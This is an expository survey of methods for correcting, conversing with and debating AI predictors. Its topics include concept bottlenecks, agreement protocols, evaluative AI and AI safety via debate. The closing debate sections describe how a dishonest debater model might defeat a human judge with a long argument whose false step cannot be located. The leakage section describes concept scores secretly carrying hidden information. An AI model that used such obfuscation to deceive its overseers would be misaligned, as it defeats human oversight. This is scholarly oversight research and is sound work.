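This approach works with any model that can learn from examples, whereas the gradient penalty needs a model whose slopes a program can compute. It also tests whole changes, such as removing the word, so it would also detect a hidden jump in a network's output. However, someone has to decide how to alter each feature sensibly. Changing a patient's age at random while keeping the medical history can create the same kind of impossible patients that cause problems for SHAP.

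Both methods let people say only that a feature shouldn't count, so neither could teach the model that asthma is dangerous. CAIPI might even do harm. It would copy the record of an asthmatic who survived thanks to intensive care, remove the asthma, and still list the patient as a survivor. This would make similar patients without asthma look safer than they are.

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets people say that a feature should count for or against an answer. In its system for recommending research papers, a user who sees the word "agents" in an explanation can ask for more papers about agents. The system finds other papers that contain the word, labels them as interesting to this user, and retrains the model. It gives more weight to papers similar to the one the user was looking at, because advice can be right in one area and wrong in another. For example, someone who likes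 papers on BERT, a language model, may have no interest in biology papers on the BERT gene.

The same method can correct a wrong answer. Suppose an image classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder because of the helmet. The user marks the skis as evidence against skateboarding, and the system retrains the classifier on images with similar regions, labeled "not skateboarding". Lee and colleagues found that explaining and correcting can conflict, because the features that most influence a prediction aren't always useful for people to change. The new labels are also guesses. For example, the method would label asthmatics as high-risk, much like the relabeling that Caruana and colleagues criticized for confusing receiving care with dying.

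### Resetting a concept

All these methods assume that the model's inputs, or the pieces an explanation divides them into, mean something to the person. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the designers build the meaning into the middle of the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the calculation into two stages:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns an x-ray x into scores c for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space". The second stage, f, predicts the arthritis severity y from those scores alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can reset that score, and the second stage recalculates the severity.

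This is an override because it leaves the first stage unchanged, so the model will make the same mistake on the next image with the same flaw. But it is more informative than rejecting the forecast, because it records which concept the radiologist disagreed about. A hospital could save these corrections and repair the first stage by retraining it on them. If the second stage is a weighted sum, as in the bird model that Koh and colleagues built, someone could also edit its weights directly.

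The designers need people to label the concepts in the training images. Whether a concept model is less accurate than an ordinary network depends on the task. Koh and colleagues used 10 concepts to grade arthritis in knees and 112 to tell apart 200 species of birds. On knees, the best concept models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for a concept model whose two stages were trained together and 24.0% for one whose stages were trained separately.

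### What a concept's name doesn't show

Training the stages together can improve accuracy by letting the concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Researchers call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model for recognizing men used its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team.

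In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters for corrections, using a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The model uses concepts such as tumor grade, which measures how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but that isn't one of the concepts. If the model detects some sign of spread, it may encode that information in the grade score.

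Suppose the first stage gives high-grade tumors a score of 0.8 if the cancer seems confined and 0.95 if it seems to have spread (these numbers are invented). The doctor reads both scores as "high grade", but the second stage has learned to recommend different treatments for them. If the first stage scores a confined high-grade tumor as low-grade, a doctor who resets the score to 1 will unknowingly cause the second stage to respond as if the cancer had spread.

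Parisini and colleagues define leakage with *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Information about the answer has leaked if the model's score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the concept's true value does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. Weak training on the concepts makes both kinds of leakage more likely. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in training, replacing the model's concept scores for knees with the true values made its forecasts slightly worse.

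Forcing every concept to be a yes or no prevents the second stage from using the difference between values such as 0.8 and 0.95. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models restricted this way start out much less accurate and improve more slowly when people correct only a few concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that must recognize reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless the missing information gets through some other way. Generating the list automatically hasn't solved this, since the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes permitting leakage but also training the model to answer correctly when someone has set every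 concept to its true value, so that resetting concepts still works.

This addresses the danger in the tumor example, where the reset misled the model. But it doesn't give the doctor a faithful rationale, because a list of concepts without the spread of the cancer still omits part of what determined the recommendation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, with or without leakage. That is true, but a model without leakage can't base its recommendation on a fact missing from the list. That may justify some loss of accuracy for a doctor who has to decide whether to trust the recommendation.

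### Corrections in plain language

Marking features and resetting scores both restrict people to the terms a designer provided. In 1959, the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by making statements to it. Language models make this look possible, because they accept any sentence as input.

A doctor could tell a language model that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and its later answers in that conversation may change. This goes further than an override, but it doesn't repair the model, because the weights stay the same and the next conversation starts without the correction. A hospital could add the sentence to every prompt, which would have much the same effect as a repair if the model reliably followed it. To test whether it does, the hospital could change only the asthma entry in a patient's record and see whether the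 recommendation changes.

In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) go further and propose training models on people's explanations. At present, people who help train a language model often just choose the better of two responses. A teacher who prefers one explanation of a scientific idea could add that its vocabulary suits middle-school students. The comment would show which of many possible reasons led to the choice, just as a corrected reason does for a label.

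They also suggest a dialogue in which the program challenges an expert. After the expert classifies a case, the program points to a very similar case that the expert classified differently. The expert replies, for example, that some measurement is much higher in the first case. The program can then look for a third case that doesn't fit this reason and ask again. Each answer gives the program a distinction to learn, and the expert may discover that the original classification was wrong.

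These are proposals, and Dix and colleagues leave open how to use free text to train a model. One difficulty is that people's reasons usually apply only to cases like the one they are judging. An employer may prefer one applicant because of a doctorate and many publications, and another because of long experience in industry. A program that applied either reason as a general rule could misjudge other applicants.

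It is also hard to check that the model has learned what the person meant. TEIRESIAS translated a new rule back into English, so the expert could catch a mistranslation before the rule took effect. A network retrained on a doctor's sentence contains no such rule, so the doctor can only try the new model on more patients and see what it recommends.

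## The view that person and model should exchange predictions until they agree

A doctor can't usefully correct a model's reasons if they don't reflect how it reached its recommendation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model and the doctor exchange forecasts instead of reasons until their forecasts are close.

The case for exchanging predictions is that the person and the model have different information. A model may have learned from far more patients than any doctor will meet, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter in a database, such as how a patient reacts to touch. So even if the model is more accurate on average, there will be patients for whom the doctor shouldn't follow it. The doctor could override the model for those patients, but choosing one forecast over the other discards the information behind the rejected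 one. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add that explanations have had mixed results in experiments and sometimes mislead people, and they propose exchanging forecasts instead.

### What a forecast reveals

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree. They start from the same correct *prior*, meaning the same probabilities for everything before either sees any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates by the rules of probability. If their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

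The theorem works because a forecast is evidence. A doctor who hears a well-informed colleague put the chance of disease at 90% learns that the colleague has seen something that points strongly to disease, without learning what it was. If the colleague still says 90% after hearing the doctor's estimate of 25%, the doctor learns more, because the colleague has now taken the doctor's evidence into account.

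Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how people reach common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that taking turns announcing probabilities is enough to reach it, and that people agree after finitely many rounds if the number of possible situations is finite. In 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved a bound on the number of messages needed that doesn't depend on how complicated the evidence is. With probability at least 1 − δ, two people's estimates come within ε of each other after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ).

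All three results assume perfect reasoners. A doctor and a neural network don't share a prior, and even if they did, computing the exact probability after each message could be infeasible.

### Two signals that conflict

In an invented example of such an exchange, half of a group of patients have a disease. The model's data indicate the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients, and the doctor's examination does so for 75%. The model and the doctor make their mistakes independently. Alone, the model would give each patient a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of having the disease, and the doctor would give 0.75 or 0.25.

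A positive signal from the model is nine times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one (0.9/0.1). A positive examination is three times as likely (0.75/0.25), and a negative one a third as likely. The prior odds are even, so if the model's signal is positive and the examination is negative, the odds of disease are

1 × 9 × ⅓ = 3

which is a probability of 0.75.

The model first predicts 0.9. The doctor, who would have predicted 0.25 alone, combines the two signals and answers 0.75. The doctor would have answered 0.96 after a positive examination, so the model can infer that the examination was negative and also moves to 0.75. They agree after three messages, although the model is never given the doctor's findings.

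| Model alone | Doctor alone | Agreed forecast | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 35% |

The squared error of a forecast is the square of its difference from the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if healthy. It averages 0.090 for the model alone, 0.188 for the doctor alone and 0.080 for the agreed forecasts. Averaging the two original forecasts gives an error of 0.103, which is worse than using the model alone.

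The agreed forecast is modestly better than the model's, but for some decisions the improvement doesn't change the choice. The two forecasts are always on the same side of 50%, so a doctor who treats everyone above 50% would make the same choices by following the model alone. But if the treatment is dangerous and the doctor wants to be 80% sure before giving it, the doctor would not treat patients whose agreed forecast is 75%. The model alone would have put them at 90%, and they would have been treated.

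### Calibration within a conversation

The protocol of Collina and colleagues keeps the conversation but requires something easier to achieve than perfect reasoning. The model and the doctor consider a new patient each day. The model gives its forecasts in odd rounds and the doctor in even ones. The exchange stops when one side gives a forecast within ε of the other's last one, and both then learn the outcome.

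Both sides have to be *conversation calibrated*. Ordinary calibration means that of the patients to whom the doctor gives 70%, about 70% turn out to be ill. Conversation calibration means that this also holds separately for each forecast the model might have made just before. In symbols, for every round in which the doctor speaks and every pair of forecasts v′ and v,

Σ (v − y) = 0

where y is the outcome and the sum covers the days on which the model has just said v′ and the doctor answers v. The model has to meet the same condition in its own rounds.

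Suppose the doctor in the example ignored the model and always reported a probability based on the examination alone. A quarter of all the patients the doctor put at 0.25 would be ill, so the doctor would be calibrated in the ordinary sense. But among those patients, three-quarters of the ones the model had just put at 0.9 would be ill, so the doctor would fail the stricter test.

A perfect reasoner with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, but much weaker reasoning is enough. Forecasts only have to be right on average given the last thing the other side said, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues show how to make any existing model meet the condition. Their program starts with the model's own forecast. After that, it keeps a separate record for each round and each range of replies, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and picks forecasts that stay calibrated against the outcomes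 in that record, without using the patient's data again.

The underlying model never changes, so this is not a repair, although the program may learn to respond better to the doctor's replies.

### Why the exchange ends

Take the days on which the model said v′ and the doctor answered v. Since the doctor is conversation calibrated, the average outcome on those days is v. It follows that

average of (v′ − y)² = average of (v − y)² + (v′ − v)²

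so the doctor's answer has a smaller squared error than the model's forecast, by the square of the distance between them. When the doctor in the example answers 0.9 with 0.75, the error for those patients falls from 0.21 to 0.1875, a drop of 0.15².

A conversation ends when an answer is within ε of the last forecast, and any larger revision cuts the error by at least ε². So while at least a share δ of the conversations are still going, each round lowers the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. That average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound without his assumption that both sides reason perfectly. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the two sides come within 0.1 of each other on at least 90% of days, after at most 1,000 rounds.

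The 1,000 forecasts are a worst case, and no doctor will exchange that many about one patient. A model that starts with an average error of 0.09 allows only about 90 such reductions, and the example above needed three messages. Data may be the greater obstacle, because the guarantee applies to a long run of patients. With the program described above, the length that Collina and colleagues prove sufficient grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion patients at the same settings, before constant factors.

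The same reasoning shows that, with enough data, the final forecasts are on average at least as accurate as either side's first ones, and that longer conversations bring larger gains. For an individual patient, the agreed forecast can still be worse than the first.

Doctors may prefer to name a treatment instead of a probability. Each side then names the action with the highest expected benefit, measured from 0 to 1, and they agree when each side's estimates put the other's choice within ε of the best. Each round without agreement raises the average benefit by an amount proportional to ε rather than ε², so the bound falls to about 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds.

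But an action conveys less than a probability. If the doctor in the example says "treat" at any probability above 0.5, she gives the same reply at 0.75 and 0.96, and the model can't tell what the examination showed. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that this loss can be permanent. In one of their puzzles, the best action depends on three facts, two known to one side and one to the other. When they exchange exact probabilities, each message passes on one more fact. If they exchange actions instead, every message repeats the first fact, and they end up with the wrong action a quarter of the time.

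### Agreeing at once and learning nothing

Two sides can agree on a prediction while each still has information the other needs. In the earlier example, two drugs each cure a disease alone but cancel each other out. Suppose the model has information only on whether the patient takes drug A, and the doctor only on whether the patient takes drug B. Half the patients on A recover, and so do half of those not on it, so the model predicts a 0.5 chance of recovery. The doctor predicts 0.5 for the same reason, and the exchange ends immediately because they agree.

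Half of these patients recover, so both forecasts are perfectly conversation calibrated. Yet the doctor's and the model's information together determines the outcome. If the model had added "the patient is taking drug A", the doctor could have worked out whether the patient would recover.

Researchers have known since 1982 that people can agree without having pooled what they know, and *Collaborative Prediction* illustrates this with the same pattern, using two random bits. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show how much reward two parties can lose this way. The parties see different things and share a reward of at most 1. In some games, c well-chosen bits of communication would be enough for perfect decisions, but the parties agree on an action immediately and earn no more than 2^(−c/2), which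 is about 0.03 when c is ten. They could keep talking until their agreement is sure to last, but in some games this takes longer than telling each other everything they have seen.

Bedaywi and colleagues propose designing the messages instead. Their program sorts each party's possible observations into a few groups that matter for the decision, and each party reports its group. For the two drugs, one side would need to send only one bit, "taking it" or "not taking it". Whenever a short exchange could produce good decisions, this method finds one that does nearly as well. But the program has to know in advance how often each combination of observations occurs and how good each action would be in that case. It would lack this information for a doctor's impression of how a patient reacts to touch, which is valuable partly because nobody has recorded it in that form.

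The pneumonia records show a different weakness, caused by judging forecasts by outcomes. Suppose the model estimates an asthmatic patient's risk of dying at 5%, and the doctor answers 30% and orders intensive care. Because that care usually works, a doctor who wanted to be conversation calibrated would learn to say 5% too. They would then agree on the misleading number, and asthma might never come up because neither has to give a reason.

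### When agreement does pool knowledge

*Collaborative Prediction* measures success against the best predictor, from a chosen family, that could use everything both sides know. The paper proves that the two sides can match this predictor without sharing their data if their own families of predictors meet a *weak learning* condition. The condition requires that whenever some joint predictor beats a constant forecast, at least one side has a predictor that beats a constant forecast using only its own information. That side's advantage can be slight, but the condition must hold for every possible distribution of cases.

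The two-drug rule fails this test. A joint predictor gets every patient right, but neither the person nor the model alone can do better than predicting 0.5 for every patient.

Predictors that add a contribution from each side, such as linear models, meet this condition. If the sum of the two contributions predicts the outcome better than a constant does, it must tend to rise with the outcome, so at least one of the contributions must too. The side that makes that contribution can then use it, perhaps scaled down, to beat a constant without the other side.

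To see why this is enough, suppose a joint predictor could beat 0.6 on the group of patients for whom the two sides have settled on that forecast. By the weak learning condition, one side could then also beat it alone. So if each side keeps using its own information wherever that would improve its forecasts, they can't get stuck at a forecast that a joint predictor would beat. This asks more of the doctor than conversation calibration does, because no predictor in the doctor's family may do better than the doctor's forecast, given that forecast and the model's last one.

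Collina and colleagues also prove that their argument needs the condition. For any families that violate it, there are data on which neither side can improve alone but a joint predictor could do better. They show that the conversation can matter even with linear predictors, by constructing a case in which no formula for combining the two opening forecasts does as well as the best joint predictor.

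The result covers a lot of ordinary forecasting, where each new fact makes the outcome somewhat more or less likely. But with linear predictors, the two sides are guaranteed only to match the best weighted sum of what they know. For the two drugs, that sum is still 0.5 for everyone.

### Are people conversation calibrated?

A program can make the model conversation-calibrated, but the doctor has to achieve this without help. Neither of the two papers on agreement tests whether people can. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people respond to a single AI forecast, and most of it is discouraging.

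*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

Either error would break conversation calibration. Suppose the doctor in the two-signal example treated the model's signal as no stronger than the examination. If the model's signal was positive and the examination negative, the doctor would say 0.5, although 75% of such patients would be ill. The second error leads to double counting. If the examination only picks up something already in the model's data, a positive result adds nothing and the probability should stay at 0.9, but a doctor who assumes independence will raise it to 0.96. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone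 can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. The study recorded 60,252 changes in these estimates, many of them zero.

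Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, and less when they had been unsure. A perfect reasoner who gave every verdict the same weight would do the opposite. For example, a verdict that tripled the odds would raise a belief of 50% to 75%, but a belief of 5% only to 14%. When the AI agreed with participants who were already fairly confident, they hardly changed their beliefs. After an "Over 21" verdict, the average change became negligible once the starting belief was above about 62%. By contrast, the doctor in the example goes from 0.75 to 0.96 after such confirmation.

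This doesn't prove that the participants' final beliefs were miscalibrated. Someone whose confident first impressions are often wrong should change their belief a lot when contradicted, and someone who starts out overconfident may be right to ignore confirmation. The AI also gave only a verdict, and the exchange ended after one reply.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer exchange. Fifty people estimated how many triangles, squares or stars were in a cluttered picture that they saw for one second. Each guess was a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that saw a noisy version of the picture replied with its own set of numbers. The person then looked again for half a second and revised the guess, and the AI replied once more before the person's final guess.

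The AI led some people to the right answer and others away from it. With one version of the AI, people whose first guess contained the right number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, and 5.1% of the time when the set included it. With another version, people whose first guess missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it, and 6.4% of the time when it did not.

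Noorani and colleagues object to agreement as a goal because it treats the person and the AI as equals when only the person is accountable for the decision. They would instead require the AI's set of possible answers to rarely omit the truth when the person's guess includes it, and to supply the truth reasonably often when the person has missed it. The user chooses a target rate for each kind of error. After each case, the AI makes its sets more inclusive if it has just made one of these errors and slightly less inclusive otherwise. This keeps the error rates near their targets over time however people behave, so the person need not be calibrated. But the guarantee covers only the AI's sets, and the person may still choose badly.

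Practice might also make people better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged the probability that an image showed a "blast", an immature blood cell. They first learned the right answer after each judgment, then saw an AI's predictions, and finally worked without feedback. One group saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, another saw well-calibrated ones, and the third saw only yes-or-no predictions. The miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each side should simply be as well calibrated as possible. This may be because people tend to be overconfident and an overly cautious AI offsets that.

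A program can learn to correct for a consistent bias. The doctor who underweights the model says 0.5 whenever the signals conflict. With enough past cases, a program would learn that 75% of patients are ill when this 0.5 follows the model's 0.9, and 25% when it follows 0.1. It could then replace the doctor's 0.5 with 0.75 or 0.25. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their puzzles, such a correction recovers all the lost information if the speaker never states the same forecast for two different beliefs.

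They tested the idea on pairs of AI agents. Each agent saw half the squares of a small maze, and the two took turns stating probabilities for the next move. For three of the four language models tested, this worked no better than naming a move. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. Some of this improvement was trivial, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A rule that only replaced any preference for up or left did about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

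### Putting reasons back into the exchange

The example of the two drugs strongly supports letting each side explain its reasons. But saying more doesn't always help. When Shi and colleagues had two of the models pass on their full responses, including their reasoning, the pairs solved almost none of the mazes, even though one of these models could solve more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

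Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues offer a more structured exchange, which they call a protocol for two-way intelligibility. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag with the sender's response to the last message. A party that accepts both the prediction and the explanation sends "ratify". If it accepts only one of them, it sends "revise" if it changes its own position and "refute" if it doesn't. If it accepts neither, it sends "revise" or "reject".

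Under these rules, the two sides in the drug example would not stop when they both predict 0.5. The doctor can't ratify because their explanations differ, with one mentioning drug A and the other drug B. The obvious response is to combine the two facts and revise.

The exchange is intelligible to a party if the other's messages lead it to ratify or revise, and two-way intelligible if this holds for both. An observer can therefore judge intelligibility from the record of a conversation, without asking people whether they feel they understand. But a plausible but unfaithful explanation can also persuade a doctor to ratify or revise, and the tags would be the same.

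In a later trial, Srinivasan and other colleagues paired a language model with a human expert, or with a database of expert knowledge standing in for one, on tasks from radiology and drug discovery. These early experiments produced exchanges that met the definition of intelligibility in one or both directions. They did not test whether the explanations were faithful, or whether a doctor would have made better decisions with them than with the predictions alone.

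## The view that people should hear the case for each option before deciding

A recommendation with a rationale gives a doctor only one side of the case. If a model rates a pneumonia patient "low risk" and cites a young age and a normal temperature, nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to consider reasons against sending the patient home. The fourth proposal is to present the other side before the doctor decides.

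In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one possibility and look only for evidence that supports it. Explanations do little to prevent this, because they usually justify the recommendation. Miller compares such systems to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. A second friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the case for and against it. When Miller described both friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

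That doesn't show that people decide better with Prudence. Miller also cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it.

The opposing case can come from the system itself, from the person's own disagreement with the model, or from a second model that argues the other side.

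### Evidence without a recommendation

In Miller's proposal, *evaluative AI*, the system usually doesn't give a recommendation. It narrows the options to the likely ones, the person picks one to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The person can then examine other options before making the final decision.

Miller's prototype for skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's color, its location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It lists the lesion's asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images.

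One way to calculate such evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to help people judge house prices. For a fact x and a hypothesis h, it is

log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

If good kitchens are twice as common in expensive houses as in others, a good kitchen has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7, in favor of "high price". A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

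Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence about all three prices but not the model's answer. The model misjudged half of the houses.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence about an unnamed answer | Evidence about every price |
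|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Evidence about every price greatly reduced overreliance and took no extra time, but it also led people to reject more correct answers. The third group was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the first on houses the model got right. It was at most 20.6 points more accurate on the others, since someone who avoids the model's wrong price can still choose the other wrong one. If these rates held for other models, the gain could outweigh the loss only when the model was wrong at least 24% of the time, so people using a model that is right 90% of the time would do better to see its answer.

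Withholding the answer also doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price. In a follow-up group, everyone who saw the evidence about every price chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from offering people evidence on both sides. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against. Its average squared error was 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate and 0.200 for people without help, though these differences could be due to chance. This group also took longer, spending 52 seconds per case versus 41 for each of the other two groups. Only 63% of its members looked at both sides every time.

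Both experiments used laypeople as participants. Miller intended evaluative AI for people who are accountable for important, infrequent decisions and have time to explore. He concedes that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Another argument for evaluative AI is that recommendations can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing the number. Suppose one analyst spots 50% of real matches between a suspect and the evidence and wrongly accepts 16% of false ones, while another spots 84% and wrongly accepts 50%. If half of the possible matches are real, both analysts are right 67% of the time, but the second accepts matches on less evidence and accuses about three times as many innocent people.

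In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

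Benk and Miller treat the lower standard as a hidden bias, but it isn't always harmful. The people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower standard may have corrected some excessive caution. Whether that is an improvement depends on which is worse, a missed match or a false accusation.

### Discussing the points of disagreement

In evaluative AI, the person never learns what the model would have chosen. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) keep the model's opinion but divide it into parts that a person can dispute. They tested the idea on applications to a US graduate program.

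A participant first reads an applicant's profile and sets a slider for each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how much it raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system shows the model's numbers, which are calculated with SHAP, only after the participant has set the sliders. It highlights differences of 15 points or more and invites the participant to discuss them. For example, it would highlight the applicant's grade average if the participant gave it −5 points and the model gave it +13.

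The participant might reply that the grades are less impressive than they look, because middle-ranking universities mark generously. A language model identifies the attribute and the type of argument. Ordinary code then looks up relevant facts, such as how these grades compare with those of applicants from similar universities, and the model uses them to write a reply. The participant can keep the original number, change it or continue the discussion.

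The model can also change its view, to

[ (1 − U) × A + S × P ] / (1 − U + S)

where A is the model's current number and P the participant's. U is the model's uncertainty and S is the strength of the participant's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6 (invented values), the model moves from +13 to +4. With a weaker argument, at S = 0.3, it moves to +7.

A language model grades the argument's strength on criteria such as clarity, logic and evidence. This is a weakness, because a well-written argument for a false claim can get a high grade, and any grade above zero moves the model toward the participant's view. One participant couldn't tell whether the AI had been persuaded or was programmed to give way. The change also applies only to this applicant, so it doesn't fix the model.

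Ma and colleagues compared 48 people who used this system with 51 who made a prediction, saw the model's recommendation and reasons, and then decided. Another 54 worked alone. Each person judged four applicants.

| | Recommendation with reasons | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 65% | 47% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 29% | 32% |
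| Median time per applicant | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Deliberation reduced overreliance without significantly increasing how often people rejected correct recommendations. Both groups formed an opinion before seeing the model's recommendation, so that step alone can't explain the difference. But deliberation took seven times as long, and the people who used it were not significantly more accurate than people working alone.

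The model was also right only about half the time, because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose applicants who were difficult to assess. On a yes-or-no decision, that is no better than a coin toss, so people lost little by ignoring the model. The median participant in the deliberation group moved only 8.5% of the way toward the model's prediction, compared with 54% in the other group. Ma and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for a more accurate model.

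The discussions exposed a fault that matters beyond these four cases. The model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Fifteen of the 48 participants identified biases in the model, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all.

### Two models argue and a person judges

A person may not know enough to object to a model's recommendation, but another model might. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. Each model gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that said the most useful true things. The original purpose was to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Training rewards each model for winning, so if honesty wins debates, the models should learn to be honest.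 They could then answer questions without a debate.

In one of the paper's examples, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or know about the faster service, because each model had a reason to mention what the other had left out.

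The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar must make the false answer fit every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent need only expose one contradiction. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a hidden photograph shows a cat and points to its green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above and below the spot, so Bob now needs another lie.

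Counting prime numbers shows how this could let a judge settle a question far beyond the judge's abilities. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. She must then give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one is false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice must then divide that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

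Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the judge can do any calculation whose length grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the question. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes the judge never makes a mistake.

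They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. In an argument about a patient, a debater could also invent facts, unless the judge could check them.

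### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can refute the false count of primes because he can work out which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes described a type of argument that can't be refuted this way. The dishonest debater gives a very long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false.

A lie is harder to refute than to tell when it rests on a long argument whose mistake is hard to find. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but any particular step is probably correct. A dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely sound, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

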